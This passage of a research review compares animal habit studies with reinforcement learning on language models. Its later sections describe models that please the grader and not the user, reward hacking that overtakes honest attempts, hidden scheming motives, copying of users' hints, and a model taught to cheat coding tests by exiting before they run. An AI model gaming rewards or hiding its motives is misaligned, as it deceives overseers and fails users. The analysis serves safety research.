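Schwartz concluded from the pigeons' failure that reward makes behaviour repetitive even when repetition isn't rewarded. Neuringer (2004), in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People*, attributes the failure to the requirement of exactly four pecks on each key. In a computer simulation that he and Page ran, a program that pecked at random rarely earned a reward under Schwartz's rules, because it kept making a fifth peck on one key. Without that requirement, any sequence of eight pecks would earn a reward unless it repeated the previous one, which would happen by chance only once in 256 trials on average.

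Page and Neuringer dropped the requirement in 1985, and their pigeons varied their sequences a great deal. In one condition, a sequence earned food only if it differed from each of the previous 50, and the birds pecked almost at random. To test whether rewarding variation was responsible, the researchers then gave the birds food just as often but without requiring them to vary. The sequences became less varied, and easy ones, such as eight pecks on one key, tended to become the most common.

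Animals can also learn when to vary. Page and Neuringer's pigeons repeated a fixed sequence when the keys were blue and varied their sequences when the keys were red.

Neuringer also describes a practical benefit of rewarding variation. He and his colleagues tried to teach rats a difficult five-press sequence (right, left, left, right, left), which earned a pellet whenever it occurred. Rats with no other source of pellets rarely produced it and stopped pressing. A second group got extra pellets, about one a minute, for varying their sequences, and a third got extra pellets at the same rate whether they varied or not. Both of these groups kept pressing, but only the rats rewarded for variation learned the difficult sequence. Researchers have not found the same advantage in people.

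Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that these schedules produce varied behaviour but doubt that the animals learn variation as such. On their account, each reward strengthens the sequence that earned it. When the bird repeats that sequence, it gets no reward because the sequence is no longer new, so the sequence weakens and others take its place. This cycle, repeated across many sequences, produces the variety. Nergaard and Holth point out that the comparison condition, where birds could repeat a sequence without penalty, doesn't rule this out, because no particular sequence consistently went unrewarded there.

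They also question whether the four-peck requirement explains Schwartz's failure. In one of Page and Neuringer's comparisons, birds with the requirement earned less food but produced nearly the same percentage of different sequences. Unlike Schwartz, Page and Neuringer had also imposed a half-second pause between pecks. In an experiment by Morris, fewer than 32% of pigeons' sequences were varied enough to earn a reward when they could peck freely, compared with about 75% when they had to wait two seconds between pecks.

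The dispute affects what to expect after such training ends. An animal that had learned to vary its behaviour might do the same on a new problem, while one that varied only because its routines kept failing would have no reason to. On either account, reward narrows behaviour only when the schedule keeps rewarding a narrow routine.

### Repetitive behaviour in barren cages

Captive animals may gnaw the bars of their cages or trace the same route over and over, even though this doesn't seem to gain them anything. Researchers call these routines stereotypies. They arise without training, so researchers can use them to study rigidity that doesn't come from rewarding a response too many times.

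Garner and Mason (2002), in *Evidence for a relationship between cage stereotypies and behavioural disinhibition*, studied bar-mouthing in caged bank voles. Voles that did more of it were also more likely to keep making a learned response after it was no longer rewarded. They were more active, had poorer timing, and showed signs of knowing the right response while making another. All these measures correlated with each other, which led Garner and Mason to suspect a single problem in how the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, select and suppress actions. Garner, Mason and Smith (2003), in *Stereotypic route-tracing in experimentally caged songbirds correlates with general behavioural disinhibition*, found a similar correlation in birds.

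The voles that gnawed the bars most also switched more often between different kinds of behaviour, according to innovations-report's *Stuck in a rut*, a press release about the study. An animal that has trouble suppressing actions may both repeat old ones too long and start new ones too readily.

These are correlations between individuals, so they don't show that perseveration causes stereotypies. Stereotypies might impair the control of behaviour, or stress might cause both. In striped mice, environments that reduced perseveration also reduced stereotypies. But a mouse's tendency to perseverate didn't predict whether it would develop stereotypies later, which counts against the simplest explanation, that perseveration causes them.

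The evidence that housing causes stereotypies is stronger, because researchers can assign animals to different cages. Jayne et al. (2013) cite experiments, mostly on parrots, in which better early environments led to less stereotypic behaviour. They also cite an analysis of captive mammals in which animals reared in the wild almost always showed less stereotypic behaviour than animals bred in captivity. That comparison is weaker evidence, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

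It is harder to tell which aspect of a barren cage causes the harm. The press release lists stress, frustration from failed attempts to escape, and a lack of other things to do. Only the last resembles the narrow choice of responses in the one-lever experiments, and an enriched cage may change all three at once.

### Why consistent reward can make a response fade faster

Perseveration also depends on how consistently a response was rewarded before the rewards stopped. In extinction, an experimenter stops rewarding a response and measures how long the animal keeps making it. Animals that had been rewarded every time usually stop sooner than animals that had been rewarded only some of the time.

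Part of the reason is that the change is easier to notice when every response used to be rewarded, because a single failure reveals it. When half of the responses were rewarded, it takes five failures in a row before the chance of such a run under the old schedule falls below 5%. When one in ten was rewarded, it takes 29. A rat trained on this last schedule can reasonably press 20 times without reward, because 20 presses in a row would fail about 12% of the time even if the lever still worked.

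This can't be the whole explanation, because animals that receive intermittent reward and then a stretch of consistent reward still tend to persist longer in extinction than animals that were always rewarded, even though the change should now be obvious to them. Frustration theory, which the psychologist Abram Amsel developed from the 1950s, is one explanation. An animal on an intermittent schedule often feels frustrated and then gets a reward for carrying on, so it learns to treat frustration as a cue to keep going, which an animal that is always rewarded has no chance to learn.

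More training can add to the effect. Researchers in the 1960s described an overlearning-extinction effect, in which extra practice with consistent reward makes a response fade sooner. *The effect of overtraining on reversal learning under conditions of no nonreinforcement* (Fidell and Birch, 1967) cites work on it. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Dhawan's overtrained rats had succeeded on nearly every trial, but after the switch they went back to the old bowl more often than the other rats did.

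Overtraining slowed extinction in *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), in which rats learned to avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform. The researchers trained some rats for 8 days and others for 20, then gave both groups 4 days of extinction training, in which the rats could not use the platform and no shock came. Most of the rats trained for 20 days continued to avoid afterwards. When the researchers extended extinction training to 10 days, in proportion to the longer avoidance training, rats trained for 20 days behaved much like those trained for 8.

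When a rat avoids shocks by staying on the platform, its experience is the same whether the shocks are still on or the experimenter has switched them off, so its own behaviour keeps it from discovering the change. By contrast, a rat working for food finds out as soon as the food fails to arrive.

This makes "brittle" harder to apply than it seems. In the tone experiments by Thrailkill, Bouton and their colleagues, consistent reward produced more rigid behaviour when the food lost its value. But consistent reward usually makes behaviour less persistent when the food stops coming. If that pattern held for these rats, the consistently rewarded group would look rigid when the food was devalued and flexible when it was withheld.

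## Whether explanations of animal habit apply to language models

Psychologists disagree about why an overtrained rat keeps working for food it no longer wants. The cause could be that its behaviour has stopped varying, that the reward has become predictable, that the rat relies on a stored value for the action instead of planning, or that it has repeated the action so often. RL on language models reproduces some of these conditions more closely than others, so how far the rat findings apply to models depends on which explanation is right.

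*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives habitual actions as an example of model-free RL in animals. Model-free RL learns which actions are rewarded without learning a model of their outcomes. GRPO is model-free, but it can still produce goal-directed behaviour if the prompt states the current goal and the language model has learned how people pursue such goals. The more specific parallels between GRPO and theories of animal habit are based on structural similarities between the two kinds of learning. The psychologists who developed those theories did not propose these parallels, which remain untested.

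### Behaviour that stops varying

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a link between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) turns this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a rat remembers how often it pressed a lever, and how much food it got, in each of the last few stretches of time. If 0, 5, 10 and 20 presses brought 0, 0, 1 and 2 pellets, the correlation between presses and pellets is 0.97, and the rat learns that pressing brings food. An overtrained rat might press 15 times in every stretch, so differences in pressing can't explain why some stretches bring more food than others.

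In the model, this correlation sets a goal-directed strength *g*. A separate habit strength *h* grows when a press brings more reward than the rat expected. The tendency to press depends on

*I* · *g* + *h*,

where *I* is 1 if the rat wants the food and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that early in training *g* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.3. Devaluation then cuts the total from 0.7 to 0.3. If *g* later falls to 0.05 while *h* rises to 0.8, devaluation cuts the total only from 0.85 to 0.80, and the rat barely slows down.

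In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on ratio and interval schedules, matching the chance that a press would bring food. Only the ratio-trained rats pressed less after the food was devalued, so the probability of reward can't explain the difference. The theory also fits Holland's finding that rats trained on two levers still formed habits when both levers delivered the same food. Food arrives at much the same rate whichever lever the rat is pressing, so the rate of pressing either lever is not strongly correlated with the rate of food.

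The evidence from fixed-interval schedules is harder to interpret. On these schedules, food becomes available after a fixed delay, so animals press slowly after a pellet and speed up as the next one approaches. DeRusso and colleagues found that mice trained this way stayed goal-directed, while mice trained with random delays formed habits. Perez and Dickinson see this as support for their theory, because the rate of pressing kept varying. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* treats it as evidence against the theory, because the overall relation between pressing and food is the same on both schedules. The result therefore supports the theory only if animals track the correlation between pressing and food over short periods.

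Like a rat's goal-directed control, GRPO depends on variation. When the rat's behaviour stops varying, that control weakens and habit remains. GRPO, however, stops learning from a problem once the model's attempts at it stop varying, so extra training on that problem should preserve whatever rigidity the model already has without adding more.

If Dickinson's account applies to language models, a model whose attempts lead to different results and rewards should adapt better when the user's wishes change than one whose attempts all earn the same reward. The effect may be weaker than in rats, because a rat has to press a lever to learn what the lever does, while a pretrained coding model has already read a great deal about what tests are for.

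### Reward that becomes predictable

Bouton and his colleagues propose that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once the reward is predictable. They build on a theory by Pearce and Hall, in which attention to a signal depends on how surprising its outcome has been. In simplified form,

attention = |reward received − reward expected|.

If a tone always brings one unit of food, the expectation rises to 1 and attention falls to 0. If it brings food half the time, the expectation settles at 0.5 and every outcome differs from it by 0.5. Bouton extends this idea from signals to the animal's own actions.

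The proposal grew out of the tone experiments in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits* (Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues, 2018). At first, 30-second tones produced no habit, but eight-minute tones did. The longer tones gave the rats more time to press without a break, but also meant that they earned food during every tone. When the team returned to 30-second tones, ensuring that the rats earned food during every tone was enough to produce a habit.

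The follow-up with 6-second tones gave the same result with rewards about ten times as frequent. A lever sliding into the chamber produced habits even when it led to a reward only half the time. Bouton suggests that the lever is easier to notice, so missed rewards weaken its effect less, but he says the difference isn't fully understood.

A later experiment changed the rats' attention more directly. In *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, food became available after a fixed 60 seconds, so the rats had to keep track of time. When the researchers added cues that made this easier, without changing how predictable the food was, the rats formed habits. This suggests that DeRusso's fixed-interval mice may have stayed goal-directed for another reason, which is that they were paying attention to the time.

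If habits come from lost attention, a surprise should reverse them. Bouton and his colleagues switched overtrained rats from grain to sugar pellets, or from sugar to grain, for one session. When the team then devalued the original food, these rats pressed less for it, while rats that had no surprise kept pressing.

GRPO has a similar measure of surprise in the gap between each reward and the group's average. This gap controls how much the model changes, though, and not how carefully it acts. (Language models do contain a mechanism called attention, which draws information from earlier text, but predictable reward doesn't switch it off.)

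The reasoning that a model writes before it acts may be a closer counterpart to a rat's attention. If the model's usual fix always passes, checking first what the user wants earns no extra reward, so the reward does nothing to maintain checking. By analogy with the tone experiments, a model whose usual fix always passes should check less than one whose fix passes half the time. Researchers couldn't test this with GRPO alone, because the model that always succeeds would learn nothing. They would need to train that model another way, such as by having it imitate its successful attempts.

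### Stored values that replace planning

An animal can predict what its action will lead to, or it can rely on a stored estimate of how much reward the action has brought. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) propose in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain does both and follows whichever estimate is more certain.

A rat that plans would work out that pressing the lever delivers a pellet, that going to the food tray reaches it, and that eating it is now disgusting, so the value of pressing would drop at once. A stored value is a number attached to "press the lever" with no information about pellets, so it stays high until the rat presses again and gets a bad result.

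Early in training, planning is more reliable because it makes better use of limited experience. With more training, stored values become more accurate, while each step of planning still adds some error. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, stored values eventually controlled lever pressing, but planning still controlled going to the tray, which is only one step from the food. With two actions and two foods, there was less experience with each action, so planning kept control of both. This could also explain why rats with two levers often stay goal-directed.

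Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which overtrained rats still visited the tray less after devaluation, as the theory predicts. This evidence is weak because the effect was significant only when the analysis combined these rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

Other lesion studies support the idea of two systems. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps overtrained rats goal-directed, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. But Bouton describes an experiment where inactivating one prefrontal area reduced only a moderately trained response and inactivating another reduced only an extensively trained one, although both responses were sensitive to devaluation and therefore goal-directed. Some of these brain regions may therefore respond to the amount of training rather than to whether the animal is planning.

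Planning is also less closely tied to devaluation sensitivity than the theory suggests. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* argues that planning can lead an animal to ignore a devalued outcome. In three experiments with 2,572 people, Melnikoff (2025) found that planning shaped automatic judgements as well as deliberate ones, so a quick response need not come from a stored value.

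In a language model, the nearest parallel to acting from habit rather than planning is answering immediately rather than reasoning through the consequences first. If the parallel holds, a model should be most likely to follow an outdated routine when it can't reason in writing, and when the action is many steps from its result. GRPO contains no explicit rule for choosing between a habit system and a planning system according to which is more certain, although a network might learn something similar.

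Language models can also identify the best action and fail to take it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, models in one experiment identified the best action 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases they chose something else, usually an action that had worked before. This looks like an old preference overriding a plan, but the researchers' RL can't have caused it, because they applied RL afterwards and it helped close the gap.

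### Repetition on its own

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that an action becomes a habit simply because an animal repeats it. Each time the animal takes an action in a situation, its habit strength *H* moves a little closer to 1:

new *H* = *H* + α(1 − *H*)

The strengths of the actions the animal didn't take move towards 0. If α is 0.01 and an action's *H* starts at 0, *H* reaches 0.63 after 100 consecutive repetitions and 0.99 after 500. Reward doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because it gives the animal a reason to repeat the action. In a related book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that several older accounts of habit also leave out reward.

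There is evidence that repetition has some effect of its own. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found that people tended to choose options they had chosen often before, regardless of how much reward those options had given, though reward had a larger effect. *Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation*, which followed people taking vitamin C, found that each repetition strengthened the habit more when people experienced the behaviour as rewarding. This result is hard to explain if reward builds habits only by causing repetition.

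The tone experiments are a bigger problem for the theory. In the follow-up with 6-second tones, both groups had the same number of rewarded trials, so the rats that earned food on half their trials had twice as many trials in which to press. The theory predicts that these rats would form the stronger habit, but they stayed goal-directed. Perez and Dickinson also object that the theory needs arbitrary assumptions to explain why ratio and interval schedules have different effects.

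The theory that repetition alone causes habits fits GRPO poorly, because an attempt that earns exactly the average reward changes nothing, however often the model repeats it. The theory fits supervised fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning makes each worked example more likely whether or not the example earned a reward. If the theory is right, repeated fine-tuning on the same examples should produce more rigidity than RL does. Aphale and Liu's heavily fine-tuned models did write near-identical programs before RL began, but this shows only that they lost variety, not that they would ignore a change in what the user wanted.

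### Differences between a rat and a language model

Even the best-supported explanation of animal habit might not apply to language models, because animals and these models differ in what they know and when they learn.

| Feature | Rat in a lever experiment | Language model in RL | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward | Rewarded actions become more likely | Attempts that beat the group's average become more likely | Structural |
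| Type of learning | Habit | Model-free RL | Dupoux and colleagues |
| Knowledge at the start | Must discover what the lever does | Has learned from vast amounts of text what people want and how they get it | Structural |
| Finding out that the goal has changed | Must combine two separate memories | Can read it in the prompt | Structural |
| Learning after training | Continues | Usually stops | Dupoux and colleagues, for the model |

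Just before it acts, a language model can read in its prompt that the goal has changed, while a rat has to work this out from memory. This should make habits less likely in the model. If RL made a model ignore such a clear statement, that would be stronger evidence of rigidity than the same failure in a rat.

Any habit is more serious in a model that doesn't learn after training. A rat presses a lever less and less once the lever stops delivering rewards, but Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed AI models learn "essentially *nothing*". A model can still adapt within a conversation, but it usually starts the next one with the same routine, as does every other copy. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, which can help or cause a new problem. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give the example of an assistant that acts on a stored fact about a user who has since moved house.

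### A devaluation test for language models

Experimenters can devalue an outcome for people through instructions alone. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, people swiped left or right to earn gold or silver coins of equal value, and each type of coin went into its own virtual piggy bank. The experimenters then told them that one bank was full and let them choose which way to swipe.

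A similar test could work for a language model. Suppose RL has rewarded a coding model equally for repairing the web version and the phone version of an app. A new prompt describes a fault in each and mentions that the company has permanently withdrawn the phone version. The researcher measures how often the model repairs each version. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to leave the phone version alone, because obeying would show only that it follows instructions.

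For comparison, the same test has to be run on the model before RL. Suppose this starting model repairs the phone version in 60% of attempts normally and in 6% after the announcement, a tenth of its normal rate. After RL the figures are 95% and 38%, so the model repairs it at two fifths of its normal rate. The trained model still responds to the announcement, but proportionally less than the starting model did. If that fraction kept growing with more RL, that would be good evidence of a growing habit.

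The model also has to believe the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues show that incomplete devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, so the researcher should ask a separate copy of the model whether anyone still needs the phone version. The test should give no feedback on the repairs because, according to *Hierarchical Action Control*, extensively trained animals ignore devaluation only when the experimenter withholds the outcome. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability, so the model must also be capable of acting differently.

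A model might keep repairing the phone version because it expects the grader to reward the repair. That would be goal-directed behaviour aimed at the wrong goal, and a second test could distinguish it from habit.

| Cause of the behaviour | User no longer wants the result, but the grader rewards it | User wants the result, but the grader no longer rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | Stops | Continues |
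| Pleasing the grader | Continues | Stops |
| Habit | Continues | Continues |

One kind of test may not be enough to identify a habit. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, found that a devaluation test and a task that changes the correct response gave different results when people had to respond quickly. The nearest equivalent of time pressure for a language model is preventing it from reasoning before it acts.

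A short search found no study that ran a devaluation test on a language model after RL, though several come close. In *Rigid adaptation in LLM reversal learning* (2026), models chose between two options 250 times while the chances of winning changed, but the value of a win stayed the same. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, also studied changes in what an action leads to, without making the result unwanted. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes but does not run an experiment that would change what a result is worth. It would adjust a model's internal activity so that one type of maze tile acts as a reward and another as a punishment, and then swap them.

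The experiments in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* varied what a model's work would lead to, which is closer to devaluation. The models did not seem to do better work for outcomes they said they preferred, although calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" did change the quality of their essays and grant abstracts. A model whose effort never depended on the outcome could fail a devaluation test without having formed a habit.

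## Whether similar outputs mean unchanged motivations

The evidence for the conservative view comes from outputs, test scores and parameters, none of which shows why a model acts as it does. A coding model may repair a login page to give the user a working login or to get a high score, and RL rewards the same code in both cases. How useful the conservative view is for safety depends on whether a model's motives stay the same when its outputs do.

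### Training explores motives as well as actions

Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that RL explores both what a model does and why it does it. They treat a motivation as a high-level feature of the character the model is playing. They take this idea from Anthropic's account of the assistant as one of many characters that a pretrained model can play.

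Rewards constrain a model's actions only loosely, and its motives even less. In a negotiation game, for example, a model might close the same deal through honest collaboration, flattery or subtle coercion. Each of those actions could come from many different motives. A nice model and a deceptively nice one may behave differently only in situations that training didn't cover.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern's chance of surviving training depends on both selection and how likely the pattern was beforehand, much as a Bayesian combines evidence with a prior. If two motives earn the same reward, the prior determines which is more likely to survive, which is roughly what the conservative view needs to be true.

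Because different motives can lead to the same actions, Riché and colleagues think developers can steer a model's motives without keeping it away from high-scoring actions, so training should counteract the steering less. They also expect motives to drift more as developers use more computing power for RL, and they warn that a model that understands its own training could control what it explores to influence the result.

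Riché and colleagues acknowledge how little of this anyone has tested. No experiment they cite cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from the effect of exploring actions. A method that changes what a model says about its motives may leave the real causes of its behaviour unchanged, and a model could learn to rationalise, explaining its behaviour to itself with kinder motives than the real ones. It's also possible that "motivation" is just a human interpretation of patterns in actions. They doubt this, because how a model understands its behaviour in training seems to affect what it does elsewhere.

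### A toy model in which the commoner motive wins

In July 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a toy model of what RL does when the reward is indifferent between two options. Like the toy policy that chose among three solution methods, it gives each option an adjustable score, called a logit. An average training step changes an option's logit in proportion to

π(*r* − *J*),

where π is the option's current probability, *r* is its reward and *J* is the average reward.

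Say a coding model tries to help the user in 30% of its attempts and tries to please the grader in 20%, and both kinds of attempt always pass the tests. The other 50% are muddled and always fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the logits change by

- 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.15 for helping the user
- 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.10 for pleasing the grader
- 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 for muddled attempts.

With a learning rate of 1, the new shares are about 36%, 23% and 41%. Both successful motives have grown, but the ratio between them has risen from 1.50 to 1.58. If training continues in small steps, the gap widens:

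| Attempts that fail (%) | Helping the user (%) | Pleasing the grader (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 62 | 28 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 82 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 7 | 13 |

The motivation to please the grader first becomes more common and then less common, although it never fails a test. The same effect makes an already common solution method more common relative to an equally good one. The exact optimum of an objective with a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 1.5.

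*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on models that exploit flawed rewards, gives the speed of the drift between two options that each earn a reward of 1:

rate of change of ln(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − *J*)

The drift is fast when one option is much more common than the other and many attempts still fail. It slows toward zero as the average reward approaches 1.

Geodesic then applies the model to what it calls cognitive patterns. An aligned pattern does well both in training and outside it. A misaligned pattern succeeds just as often in training but tends to fail elsewhere, and an ineffective pattern tends to fail everywhere. Geodesic ran the model from three mixtures of aligned and misaligned patterns. The three runs were indistinguishable in training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern did well outside it.

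Similarly, if the starting shares of 30% and 20% in the coding example are swapped, the model is trying to please the grader in 82% of its attempts by the time failures have dropped to 1%. It passes exactly as many tests as the model with the original shares, and the two could be writing the same programs. But they would respond very differently to a user's request that the tests don't cover.

### Luck and unequal rewards in the toy model

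A real run learns from a handful of attempts rather than the average update, so chance affects the result. Suppose two equally good motives each start out in 10% of attempts. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 53% chance that exactly one of the two motives appears, in which case training directly reinforces only that one. When Geodesic simulated many runs that began with two equally likely, equally rewarded options, some runs ended up favouring one and some the other. The runs differed less with larger batches and smaller learning rates.

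Rewards may also differ. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts solve the task 80% of the time, while reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task as intended) always works. If the hack starts out rare, training first favours honest attempts. With 30% honest attempts, 5% hacks and 65% failures, the average reward is 0.29, so the honest logit rises by 0.153 a step and the hack's by only 0.036. Later the shares might be 95%, 4% and 1%. The average reward is then 0.80, the same as for an honest attempt, so the honest logit stops moving while the hack's still rises by 0.008 a step. In this model, training always converges on the hack if it goes on long enough.

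So a rare motive with a better reward may look dormant when it isn't, and a developer who checks halfway through training would see a model getting steadily more honest. However, the example fixes the honest success rate at 80%, and a real model's rate can improve.

Geodesic also offers a reason why training might favor sincere cooperation over a hidden motive. A model that only pretends to cooperate will presumably defect sometimes. If pretending produces the rewarded action less reliably than sincere cooperation does, sincere cooperation receives slightly more reward on average and can become dominant even if it starts out much less common. This argument fails if a scheming model is patient enough never to defect during training.

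Geodesic says that its toy model doesn't prove anything about language models. The model has a single task and at most three options, and the exact curves depend on how it turns logits into probabilities. *Wrong the Same Way* adds that the drift towards the more common option comes from assuming idealised, very small steps. Under Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the update to each parameter, a shortcut that starts out less common than the correct answer can overtake it. A head start may therefore matter less in practice than in the toy model.

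### What the Price equation allows

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives a formula that holds for any learning rule. Let *s* measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let *T* be the average of *s* over the model's outputs. Let ω be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If *s*′ is the trait's measure after the step, the average changes by

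Δ*T* = E[ω*s*′] − E[*s*],

where E is an average over the old model's outputs. Adding and subtracting E[ω*s*] gives

Δ*T* = E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] + E[ω(*s*′ − *s*)].

The new probabilities must sum to 1, so the average of ω is 1, and E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] is therefore the covariance between ω and *s*:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω(*s*′ − *s*)]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The covariance term measures selection. A trait spreads if the outputs that show it become more probable, whether or not the trait contributed to their success. The other term measures transmission, the change in the trait within each output.

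For a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, transmission is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. But the motive for writing a text can change even when the text doesn't. Suppose a training step leaves the probability of every program unchanged, while the share of programs the model writes to please the grader rises from 20% to 50%. Every ω is 1, so selection is zero and the whole increase of 30 percentage points is transmission. Because any amount of transmission is compatible with an unchanged output distribution, a low KL divergence doesn't show that the model's values were preserved.

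The selection term does support the conservative view. If none of a model's outputs shows a trait, *s* is zero throughout and so is the covariance. If the trait is rare, a standard inequality limits the covariance to the spread of ω multiplied by the spread of *s*. For a trait that is either present or absent, and present in a share *p* of outputs, the spread (the standard deviation) of *s* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

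This is 0.30 when *p* is 10% and 0.03 when *p* is 0.1%. If ω has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single step can raise the more common trait by at most 3 percentage points and the rarer one by at most about 0.3. Even so, that step could more than quadruple the rarer trait, which started at only 0.1%.

Ordinary RL comes nowhere near that ceiling for rare traits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate growth rate under GRPO:

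rate of change of log-odds ∝ *g* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *g* is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations. If *g* stays constant, a behaviour takes about 75 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. The report found that a model's behaviour before RL helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the prevalence of some alignment-relevant behaviours changed dramatically. Combining the starting prevalence with the reward advantage improved the predictions.

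*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar factor for training with a KL penalty. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. If the starting model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user thinks, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and the reward has almost no variation to amplify.

The Price equation divides up a change after it has happened. It can't forecast the change, because ω depends on the model that the training step produces. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework that aims to go further by measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common.

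### A model that learns to copy hints

*Trait Hitchhiking* includes an experiment in which two ways of answering often give the same result. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt contained a user's guess, such as D, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the guess was right.

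To measure sycophancy, the team asked each trained model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. A model that works out the answer should give the same one both times, so an answer that changes to match the hint suggests copying.

| Correct hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
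| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing at random. When hints are right 90% of the time, copying and calculating lead to the same answer on about nine questions in ten. The models that trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so lack of ability doesn't explain the copying.

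GRPO could then make the copying permanent. Once a model copies the hint in all eight attempts at a question, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question, even if the hint is wrong. Narrow sampling would preserve a rule that the model picked up during RL, even though that rule earns less reward than the arithmetic the model could have learned.

Runs with equally reliable hints and the same reward rule also had different outcomes. At 90% reliability, two runs became copiers and the third did not fully become one. The runs differed in the questions they drew and the answers they happened to sample, and three runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

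Selection accounted for nearly all the change in sycophancy. The Price estimate was within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always copying. A companion experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on school mathematics. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. These changes happened mostly within five steps, while accuracy kept improving for longer. The researchers froze the layers where they measured these features, so a given text always produced the same reading. This isolated the effect of selection, but it also ruled out transmission, the kind of change that would let a motive shift while the text stayed the same.

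### Sixty runs from the same starting point

Chance can matter much more when the reward is vague. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let the chat model Qwen3.5-2B set its own rewards. It answered each of 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about itself and moral dilemmas, 16 times. After every answer, it had to name a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and GRPO used that number. When requesting the number, Zhong invited the model to shape itself in 30 runs and only asked for a grade in another 30. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

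After training, the versions of the model differed widely. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, one version claimed to be Llama-3, a rival company's model, and another claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. Some professed a blissful love of the universe, one was loyal to the Party, and one wrote hyphenated word salad. Another praised its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks, a very direct way to earn a high self-assigned reward.

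Many of the trained models also claimed to have feelings, which the original model had always denied. Zhong found that many of them would say yes to nearly any question, so these claims are poor evidence about the models' character. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most design choices.

The set-up is also unusually sensitive to accidents, because the model in training was the grader. If a run drifted by chance towards grand statements, the model could start to rate grand statements more highly, and the two changes would reinforce each other. A unit test's standards, by contrast, stay fixed during training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds a similar sensitivity in training that rewards a model according to its own assessment. Above a certain number of problems, the model came to give the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell to chance. Near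 that threshold, some runs collapsed while others with identical settings didn't. Sampling noise early in the run determined which ones collapsed, and the outcome never reversed.

Training runs can reach similar results even when the reward is vague. *What am I, if not an AI?*, a 2026 experiment, used GRPO to train two models not to identify as language models, without specifying what they should be instead. Most of the Mistral 7B runs produced the same character, a Catholic American woman. The Llama 3.1 8B runs produced a broader range, mostly rural working-class Americans. The grader scored references to being an AI, how engaging each answer was and whether the identity was coherent, and none of these criteria obviously favours Catholics. Mistral's recurring persona therefore probably came from the model's prior, meaning the personas it was already likely to produce, and sampling luck probably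 had little effect. This is consistent with the behavioral selection model.

### The same cheat with and without permission

A more serious test than the toy experiment with personas is whether a model that learns to cheat on code also becomes worse in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it can. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect so that honest solutions would fail, and told the model about ways to cheat, such as exiting the program before any test could run. Then they trained it with GRPO.

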